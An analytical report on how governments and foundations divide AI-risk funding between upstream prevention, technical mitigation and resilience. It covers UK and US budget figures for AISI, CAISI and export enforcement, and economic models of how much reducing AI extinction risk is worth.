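# Dividing public money between preventing AI risk and technical safety work

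## What counts as preventing AI risk, and what counts as mitigating it?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence systems will cause serious harm because people misuse them, they malfunction, or their makers lose control of them. Governments and charitable foundations spend money to reduce this risk. Some of the money pays officials who try to stop companies from building or releasing dangerous systems, some pays researchers who try to make the systems safer, and the rest helps health services and power companies cope when a system does harm anyway. No funder can pay for everything, so every choice has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the funder gives up.

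Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its terms are used loosely. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use: research to make systems pursue the goals their makers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, engineering for reliability, and the design of institutions to govern the technology. If a ministry puts all four under one budget heading, the total doesn't show how much went to laboratories and how much to regulators.

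### Three kinds of spending

Upstream prevention means measures that change whether anyone builds or releases a dangerous AI system, how fast, or who does it. Examples include a licence that a company must hold before it trains a very large model, export controls that keep advanced chips from certain buyers, and an international agreement to limit the training of the most capable systems.

Technical mitigation means research and engineering that make an AI system less likely to do harm once it exists. It includes research on getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment), filters that catch dangerous requests, and monitoring that lets staff notice and stop a system that misbehaves.

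Resilience spending limits the damage when AI fails or someone misuses it. It pays for cyber defence in hospitals, disease surveillance, and drills in restarting a power grid.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the field differently, separating measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who can get at them from measures that help society live with those capabilities. Licences and safety research both fall in the first group. That makes sense as a description of causes, but it hides a difference that matters to a funder. A licence needs a law and somebody with the authority to enforce it, while safety research needs scientists and usually the cooperation of the company that owns the model.

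Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sort research into risk assessment, safe development, control of systems after release, and societal resilience. They made resilience a separate heading in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. They have no heading for licences or export controls because they sought agreement on technical research and expressly not on policy. A funder who used only their list would therefore not find upstream prevention among the options.

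### One attack on a hospital network

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Suppose criminals seeking a ransom use a frontier model to find a security hole in a hospital group's network and write emails that fool its staff.

Before a company trains the model, a regulator could refuse a licence or grant one with security conditions, which is upstream prevention. During training, engineers could filter material on hacking out of the data or teach the model to refuse certain requests, which is technical mitigation. Filtering has a drawback here, because the people who defend hospital networks use the same knowledge.

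At the release stage, a rule that forbids a company to sell a model above some threshold of hacking skill, or restricts such a model to vetted customers, is upstream prevention. If the company runs the model on its own servers and filters what goes in and out, that is technical mitigation. Both lose most of their force once a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download it and small teams can cheaply strip out the safeguards. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. On that estimate, restricting one frontier model delays criminals by months, unless the rule also covers open releases. The delay still has some value if hospitals use it to repair their systems.

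Next the group uses the model. The company's staff may spot the pattern and close the accounts, which again counts as technical mitigation. Police cooperation across borders raises the chance of arrest. It doesn't change the model, so it fits best under resilience, although its purpose is to deter people from trying.

All spending at the hospital itself is resilience spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and the measures against cyberattacks follow that order. A second login check, such as a code on a phone, makes a stolen password less useful, and regular checks find weak software before an attacker does. If attackers get in anyway, dividing the network into separate segments keeps an infection in the billing office away from intensive care. Backup power and manual procedures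 keep wards open. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep ways of working that do not depend on AI, but concedes that these cost money to maintain.

Repair comes last, when technicians rebuild the systems from offline backups so that the hospital does not have to pay a ransom. Investigators establish what happened, and a report to a central body lets other hospitals fix the same vulnerability. Patients may receive compensation.

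The protection that money buys depends on where along this chain it is spent. A release rule that works protects every hospital, bank and water company at once, but only against attacks that depend on the models it covers. A second login check protects just one hospital, but it works equally well against criminals who have never used AI.

### Two borrowed schemes

The idea that acting early is better comes largely from two older fields, and people who argue about AI budgets often borrow those fields' terms.

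The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Public Health Foci of Prevention* describes three levels of prevention in public health. Primary prevention stops disease before exposure, for instance by immunisation. Secondary prevention finds disease early, ideally before symptoms, as cancer screening does. Tertiary prevention manages disease after diagnosis, with drugs or rehabilitation. This sequence applies well to AI. Licensing comes before the danger, monitoring resembles screening, and restoring a hospital's records resembles treatment.

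The scheme fits AI badly in other ways. LibreTexts' *Levels of Disease Prevention* counts both legal bans on hazards and increased resistance in the exposed person as primary prevention. That would put a ban on releasing a model in the same category as a hospital's software updates, though the first is upstream prevention and the second is resilience. Technical mitigation has no natural place in the scheme because it changes the agent of harm, which doctors can seldom do with a virus. The University of Maryland School of Nursing's *Primary, Secondary, and Tertiary Prevention* also defines primary prevention as being for people who do not yet have the disease, whereas everyone already lives with the models whose weights are public.

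Funders who borrow the term "primary prevention" from medicine should be most careful about the claim that it is the most cost-effective kind. The Merck Veterinary Manual says this is generally true, because primary prevention largely avoids the disease. That generalisation comes from vaccines and smoking, and whether it holds for chip controls is a separate empirical question.

Workplace safety ranks measures by effectiveness instead of placing them on a timeline. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, from most to least effective: elimination of the hazard, substitution of something safer, engineering controls such as guards and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and shift rules, and personal protective equipment. The top three rank higher because they reduce exposure without relying much on what people do. An archived edition of *Hierarchy of Controls* notes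 that eliminating a hazard can be cheap and simple while a process is being designed, but becomes difficult once the process is running. This applies well to AI, since a company can change its plans for a model before training but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

Still, the ranking is hard to apply to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies a shorter version from international safety standards, which puts inherently safe design above guards and guards above instructions to the user. That order is based on the assumption that features built into a product will last, while guards can fail and users can ignore instructions. With AI, the built-in features may be the fragile ones. "Unlearning", a technique meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, suppresses it in most situations, but a determined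 user can bring it back with clever prompts or a little extra training. Filtering the training data looks more durable for complex scientific knowledge than for simple tendencies such as abusive language. A hierarchy is supposed to let engineers rank measures before testing them, but they cannot do that with these measures.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that frontier AI development can be so complex that developers cannot eliminate a hazard, only make it less likely or less severe. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions. In the hospital case, the hazard consists of a capable model, a criminal group and an unrepaired network, none of which would have closed a ward alone. A factory owner controls every level of the workplace hierarchy of controls,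 whereas the developer, the criminals and the hospital are strangers to one another, perhaps in three countries. The criminals also look for weaknesses in the protections, which a workplace hazard such as a solvent does not do.

Both schemes remain useful for asking where a measure acts. They are poor guides to how much it is worth.

### Measures that cross the lines

Some measures look like one kind of spending but work as another. The most reliable way to classify them is to ask which step in the chain they would change, and who would have to act for that to happen.

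A test of whether a model can break into computer networks prevents nothing by itself, so its classification depends on how people use the result. If a law bars release above a certain score, the test is part of upstream prevention. If the company's engineers use the result to improve their filters, it is technical mitigation. If the testers warn hospitals which weaknesses the model can find, it supports resilience. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat a dangerous score as a reason to halt release or development, while others treat it as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Companies can also abandon their commitments. Wallsten gives the example of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which in February 2026 dropped its categorical promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure. A test backed only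 by a voluntary promise is therefore safer to count as technical mitigation. Even a binding rule can miss part of the danger if it covers only public release, since companies often use their newest systems internally first.

Research on verifying an agreement is hard to classify for the opposite reason. If two governments agree to limit the size of training runs, each needs a way to check the other's data centres, and engineers have to invent it. These engineers may work in the same laboratories as alignment researchers and apply for the same grants. But their work belongs with upstream prevention, because it makes a limit enforceable and does not make any AI system behave better. Wallsten describes a whole field of this kind, "technical AI governance", which includes audits and the monitoring of computing power. The value of verification research therefore depends heavily on somebody signing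 the agreement. If no one does, some of the tools may still help a national regulator to enforce a licence, but the rest will go unused.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, applies only after the damage, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that its crucial effect comes earlier, because people who expect a penalty behave differently beforehand. The type of effect depends on who expects to pay. A developer who fears a ruinous lawsuit may delay a release, which is upstream prevention. A hospital that fears claims from its patients may repair its network, which is resilience. Money paid to an injured patient is compensation. Liability has its early effects only if the threat is credible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains unclear who should answer for the harm when somebody modifies an open-weight model. Insurers could turn the threat into a yearly premium,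 though Jackson expects them to struggle to price AI risks, as they did with terrorism after 2001.

The word "mitigation" means different things in different fields. In climate policy it means cutting emissions, which is prevention at the source, and the counterpart of resilience spending is called "adaptation". Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, and it would be a mistake to read the remainder as damage control. Ziosi and colleagues follow a usage common among safety engineers, in which mitigation covers anything that reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, from filtering data to industry-wide measures. Comparing budgets across fields therefore requires looking at what the money buys rather than how it is labelled.

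### Who decides, and what counts as a decision

In most democracies the legislature has the last word on public money. Ministries propose spending and set policy, and the agencies under them hire staff and award grants. One such agency, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models and funds safety research. It has also given grants for protecting societal systems, so a single agency can pay for both technical mitigation and resilience. Foundations answer to a board instead of voters and can move faster, but they cannot issue licences or ban exports.

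Announcements about public money refer to different stages of a budget, and in the United States the amounts can differ widely between stages. A request is what the president asks Congress to provide. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme or lets it continue, often with a ceiling on what it may receive. An appropriation is the money Congress has voted for an agency. If the president requests $100 million for AI testing, an authorising law allows up to $80 million, and Congress then appropriates $30 million, all three figures may appear in the press as "funding", but the agency can commit only the $30 million. The agency gets nothing from a bill that has not passed. Foundations have a similar gap between a pledge and a signed grant.

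The budget also reflects the costs of the three kinds of spending unequally. Safety research and hospital backups cost the public roughly what the budget shows. For an export control, the budget includes the cost of enforcement but not the sales that chip makers lose.

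## What do governments and foundations pay for now?

Britain and the United States both pay officials to test frontier models, but they spend most of their other money differently. Britain's newest money goes mainly to resilience, while the largest American sum goes to an agency that enforces export controls, a form of upstream prevention. The European Union, Canada, Japan, Singapore and China also run programmes on AI safety, and private foundations pay for both policy work and technical research. The figures below cover only the British and American governments, so they don't show how the field as a whole divides its spending.

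### Britain

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. It plans to give £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, or £240 million over the four years. That is a 9% annual cut from the 2025/26 level, before adjusting for inflation.

AISI gives out some of this money as grants. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Even this small fund therefore covers both technical mitigation and resilience. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which pays outside teams for alignment research.

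In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, increased AISI's budget as part of a larger package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives amounts for four items under the heading of AI security, totalling £415 million.

AISI gets an additional £120 million to do research, test new systems and develop technical standards. This is technical mitigation, because AISI has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

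The largest item is £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million goes to disease surveillance and to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, but this is not public money. All £165 million is resilience spending, because it is aimed at outbreaks, not at any AI model that may have helped to cause them.

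Two spending lines deal with cyberattacks. A £60 million National Cyber Shield will use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to improve the country's defences. It includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security firms. A £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Both are resilience spending because they strengthen the targets of attacks.

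Of the £415 million, £295 million (71%) goes to resilience, £120 million (29%) to technical mitigation and nothing to upstream prevention. None of it funds licensing or enforcement. The closest item is preparatory work, within the Cyber Shield, on a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. Unlike a licence, which can keep a system off the market, the sandbox the Treasury wants would help firms put AI security agents into critical infrastructure.

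The Treasury did not say which years the four lines cover, and this matters most for AISI. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, AISI's budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it covers five years, the budget rises by £24 million a year. Three years is a reasonable guess, because the same package gives a separate institute for AI economics £23 million "over the next three years". The Treasury also did not say how much of the money for the three resilience lines comes from existing budgets.

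The rest of the package is mostly industrial policy, including an investment fund for British AI firms and an academy for chip design. One item, a £60 million procurement scheme, covers AI security and assurance as well as health and care. Some technical mitigation is therefore not counted in the £415 million, though the Treasury did not say how much.

### CAISI's $10 million

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 it got the name CAISI and a mandate closer to national security. It became CAISSI in 2026, though the budget documents use the older initials.

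CAISI's appropriation has not grown with its work. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* put it at $10 million for fiscal 2026, which runs from October 2025 through September 2026, and the same for each of the two years before. AISI's yearly budget is six times as large before converting pounds into dollars, and the ratio is higher after conversion.

The $10 million for CAISI is a ceiling. The statement Congress attached to the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by members of Congress, describes the $10 million as already allocated to the centre, but NIST could spend less on it and still comply with the statement.

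CAISI has had one other source of money, a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology, which it could spend in fiscal 2025 and 2026. Counting this loan, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, put the centre's working budget at about $15 million. The loan period ended before fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

For 2027 the president requested $27 million, which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* divides into an existing base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) puts the request at $28 million. The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment, since NIST's whole AI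 budget would rise by $17 million with that adjustment and $16 million without it.

The request is unusually explicit about what the increase would buy. NIST would create 34 posts and publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five. The increase works out to about $4 million per extra report in 2027 and $2.3 million from 2029, though these figures are crude because staff would also do other work. The number of reports is the only measure of results that NIST attached to the money, and it counts a report that leads a company to fix a dangerous fault the same as one that nobody reads.

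The AI increase is also the only one in a request that would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from ending one-off local projects that members of Congress had added, but NIST would also lose money for quantum science, biotechnology and cybersecurity standards. By Gates and Szakal's figures, the House version of the budget would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, down from $844 million in 2026. If that version became law, money for a larger CAISI would have to come out of other laboratory work.

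A separate bill would put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee unanimously approved it in June 2026, authorising $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is $7 million less than the president requested. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure.

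### What a fully staffed CAISI would cost

IFP estimated how much funding CAISI needs. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a Commerce Department announcement had given CAISI, then estimated the staff each would need after talking to people at leading testing organisations and comparing staff numbers at AISI. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" CAISI, able to do everything on the list, would cost $84 million.

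The four groups of tasks account for $52.0 million of the larger sum:

| Task | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run the evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Distribute findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |

The other $32 million covers support staff (one for every six to ten technical staff), a 10% margin on salaries for overheads, and then a further 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Those percentages imply that about $65 million of the $84 million would go to staff. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone, or roughly $350,000 with benefits and other running costs, so $65 million would pay for about 185 people. Computing would get less than $6 million.

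IFP's $84 million estimate comes to about $450,000 a person, and NIST's request to about $470,000 for each new post, so the totals differ mainly because of how many people each would hire. The similar figures are only limited support for IFP's estimate, because IFP took its ratio of running costs to salaries from an earlier NIST budget. The two budgets also divide the money differently. About three-quarters of IFP's total goes to staff. NIST would spend about a third of its increase on pay and benefits in the first year, when it expects some posts to be empty, and most of the rest on contracts, services and equipment. If testing frontier models needs that much besides staff, $84 million is too low.

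Salaries could also raise the cost. IFP concedes that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. The scientists in NIST's request would earn between $144,000 and $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the House science committee in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He agreed that CAISI could use more money.

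Another assumption may make the estimate too low. IFP expects most of the engineering work to come early, because it thinks a finished evaluation can run for many years before it needs a major update. But an evaluation stops giving useful information once every new model passes it, and IFP expects models to keep improving in biology, robotics and AI research. The engineers who write the evaluations may therefore never be free to move to other work.

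The $84 million is also an estimate of what a list of tasks would cost. Some of those tasks, such as promoting American standards abroad or tracking the lead of American laboratories over Chinese ones, serve national competitiveness more than safety, and the Action Plan only recommends them. The estimate doesn't show how much risk the money would remove, or whether the increase from $26 million to $84 million would be worth more than spending the same $58 million elsewhere.

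CAISI could also get money from sources other than Congress. IFP points out that the Commerce Department could move funds within NIST or draw on a departmental reserve for one-off costs, and that a proposed NIST foundation could accept gifts from companies and charities.

### Export controls

The largest American figure is for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports and investigates illegal ones. The bureau had $235 million in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), and the president requested $450 million for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill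 (2026), dated 12 November, would provide $414.2 million, including $94 million with no expiry date.

Only part of this money counts as preventing AI risk. The bureau enforces export controls on many kinds of goods, including advanced AI chips, for national security and trade reasons, and it also handles treaty compliance. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* groups the bureau with trade agencies that help businesses compete abroad and protect national security. None of the published totals shows spending on chips separately.

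If the bureau spent even a twentieth of its 2026 budget on AI chip controls, that would be almost $12 million, more than CAISI's whole appropriation. The Senate draft's increase of $179 million is about twice what IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would cost. But chip controls also aim to preserve an American lead over China, so a funder interested in safety should count only the part of this spending that makes a dangerous system less likely.

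### The stopgap

None of the 2027 figures had become law by early December 2026. President Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September that funds federal agencies until 11 December. By 30 November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Congress had still not settled the spending bills on 3 December, when a betting site put the odds of a shutdown at 17.5%, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

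Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the most likely result was another stopgap at existing funding levels. The White House suggested 31 March as the new end date, and some Democrats preferred February. A stopgap would keep the bureau at $235 million and CAISI at about $10 million, unless Congress wrote in an exception. The White House's requested exceptions included money for missile defence and fighting wildfires. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so the final 2027 budget may come from a different majority than the one that drafted the House and Senate bills.

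### The budgets side by side

Britain does not use the American stages, so the table marks British money as either allocated (in a department's plans) or announced.

| Class | Budget line | Amount | Period | Status and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream prevention (part only) | US Bureau of Industry and Security | $235.0m | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted, January 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
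| Upstream prevention (part only) | Same | $450.0m | Fiscal 2027 | Requested, spring 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| Upstream prevention (part only) | Same | $450.0m | Fiscal 2027 | Proposed in House committee, May 2026 | House Appropriations Committee |
| Upstream prevention (part only) | Same | $414.2m | Fiscal 2027 | Proposed in Senate draft, November 2026 | Senate Appropriations Committee |
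| Technical mitigation | AISI | £66m | 2025/26 | Allocated | DSIT |
| Technical mitigation | AISI | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Allocated | DSIT |
| Technical mitigation | AISI, additional | £120m | Years not given | Announced, October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| Technical mitigation | CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted, January 2026 | Federal Budget IQ |
| Technical mitigation | CAISI | $27m | Fiscal 2027 | Requested, spring 2026 | NIST |
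| Technical mitigation | CAISI authorisation | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed in House committee, June 2026 | Roll Call |
| Technical mitigation | CAISI authorisation, amended | $100m a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed and withdrawn, June 2026 | Roll Call |
| Resilience | UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Years not given | Announced, October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| Resilience | UK National Cyber Shield | £60m | Years not given | Announced, October 2026 | HM Treasury |
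| Resilience | UK vulnerability centre | £70m | Years not given | Announced, October 2026 | HM Treasury |

The rows cannot be added together. The Senate draft and the president's request are alternative figures for the same year, and a British figure that doesn't state the years it covers cannot be compared with an American figure for one year.

Britain has allotted more than twice as much new money to resilience (£295 million) as to technical mitigation (£120 million). In the United States, the largest proposed increase is for export enforcement. If Britain's total also includes the £240 million that DSIT had already planned for AISI, technical mitigation rises to £360 million and overtakes resilience. But adding Britain's existing budgets for disease surveillance and cyber defence would probably put resilience ahead again.

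The resilience class has no clear boundary. The new biosecurity laboratory would be worth having even if no AI model could help anyone make a pathogen, because it would also detect natural outbreaks. For the laboratory and the cyber lines, "AI" describes the tool that defenders use, whether or not attackers use it too. Counting the whole £295 million therefore overstates the amount spent on AI risk. But AI budgets also leave out some relevant spending, such as replacing old hospital computers, which makes hospitals harder to attack with AI.

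Part of CAISI's budget could also count as upstream prevention, because IFP wants the centre to tell policymakers how far American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones and what that implies for export controls.

An empty row for upstream prevention is weak evidence that a government does nothing, because a ban costs the treasury little to pass and a small office may be enough to enforce a rule that companies obey. A licensing system, however, needs staff to read applications, inspect companies and defend refusals in court. The October package contains no money for such staff, so any British licence for frontier models would need separate funding.

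## How much is reducing AI risk worth in total?

Judging whether governments spend too little on reducing AI risk requires an estimate of what the reduction is worth. Economists' standard method for valuing reductions in risks to life gives a fairly strong case for spending billions of dollars on AI risk. The case for spending hundreds of billions a year is weaker than its best-known version suggests, because it depends on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody has measured.

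### The price of a small risk

Governments use the value of a statistical life to price small reductions in many people's risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure measures what people will pay for a little more safety, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

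Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers get these figures by surveying people about what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by studying real choices, such as buying smoke alarms and bicycle helmets or accepting dangerous work for higher wages. American agencies rely mainly on the wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

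### Jones's short calculation

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI. He starts by assuming a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a round value of $10 million per life. Removing the whole risk would then be worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

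The $100,000 pays for protecting the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so it makes sense to spread the cost. Over twenty years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. Over ten years it comes to $10,000 a year, or about 12%. In a country of 330 million people, $5,000 per person comes to $1.65 trillion a year.

This sum is an upper limit because it is the value of removing the risk entirely. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $500 a person each year. The method is also less reliable for large risks, since people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk.

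Jones uses Covid-19 to show that spending on this scale has a precedent. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as that mortality rate, so Jones suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

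The comparison is also weak because the 0.3% counts people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't show how many lives the lost income saved. People also knew during the pandemic that staying apart would slow the spread of infection, while no measure against AI catastrophe has comparable evidence that it works.

### The full model

Jones then builds a model to find the best amount to spend when money removes only part of the risk. It describes one typical person who lives through a period of, say, ten years, at the end of which extinction either happens or doesn't. The person divides a fixed income between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk, *x*, so as to make this total as large as possible:

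u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, and V is the value of the life that follows if extinction doesn't happen. The factor β makes later years count slightly less. More spending means less consumption now but a better chance of enjoying V. The best amount to spend is the one at which another dollar would take away as much satisfaction as it would add.

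Spending lowers the risk according to a second formula:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀, and money can remove at most a share φ of it. The term with *e* makes each further dollar remove a little less than the one before. Jones sets α, which governs how fast the risk falls, by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it. He has no data on that share, so he assumes 50% and tries many other values.

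| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Under the baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Halving the risk to 0.5% lowers it to 8.3%, as does halving the value of life. If the danger is twenty years away, the figure is 10.2% a year, because there is more time to spend. These results give no weight to people not yet born. Also valuing a future population the size of today's raises the figure to 29.5%.

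The model's best amount of spending falls abruptly to zero if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the risk itself is 0.1% instead of 1%. In either case, even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from the ranges above. He repeated this with some concern for future people, and again with a risk of anywhere up to 10%.

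| Result | No weight on future people, risk up to 2% | Some weight on future people | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best amount is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The 65.1% is how often the formula gives an answer of at least 1% of GDP when every value in the ranges Jones chose is equally likely. It is not the probability that the United States should spend that much. In the January draft, Jones calls spending at least 1% of GDP "optimal" in most scenarios, but in the abstract of the later version, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, he says only that such spending "can be justified".

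### A mismatch in the model

The large results conflict with the value of life that Jones starts from. In his baseline, a life is worth $7.5 million by the time the risk arrives, because people are ten years older. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1% risk can be removed, and removing all of that half is worth 0.5% of 120 years, or 0.6 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, but by Jones's formula it removes only about two-thirds of the removable risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

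The probable cause is a mistake in units. The model measures spending in units of ten years' income, but its value for a life, 180 units, is the number of single years of consumption that $10 million would buy. In ten-year units, the value should be 18.

In the formula, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones notes that a risk of 0.1% would make the best amount zero, so with consistent units his baseline gives zero. The 15.8% he reports for a 1% risk is the answer for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% he reports for 0.5% is the answer for 5%. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are also too high.

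Jones marked the January 2025 draft as preliminary, and a later revision may handle the units differently. But a year later, Stanford's business school still reported that his modelling supported spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and more than 20% in some scenarios (Stanford GSB, 2026).

The short calculation avoids this problem and provides a simple test of the 1% figure. One per cent of GDP is $850 a person each year, or $8,500 over a decade. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the money would lower that chance by only about 0.03 points. Anyone who favours spending 1% of GDP must therefore believe that the risk is well above 1%, or that spending reduces it more effectively than Jones assumed.

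### The case without future generations

Many arguments for preventing extinction depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this is a poor basis for government policy, because many voters don't share the premise and because it would justify imposing extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that governments should instead use the cost-benefit analysis they already apply to roads and pollution, which would still support spending far more than they do now.

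Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They take their probabilities mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, and some Americans will die of other causes first, the average American's risk of dying this way in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

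The measures they propose would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and work out the benefit to Americans as follows:

- A fall of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
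- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost, and around 80% of it goes to people already alive. These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

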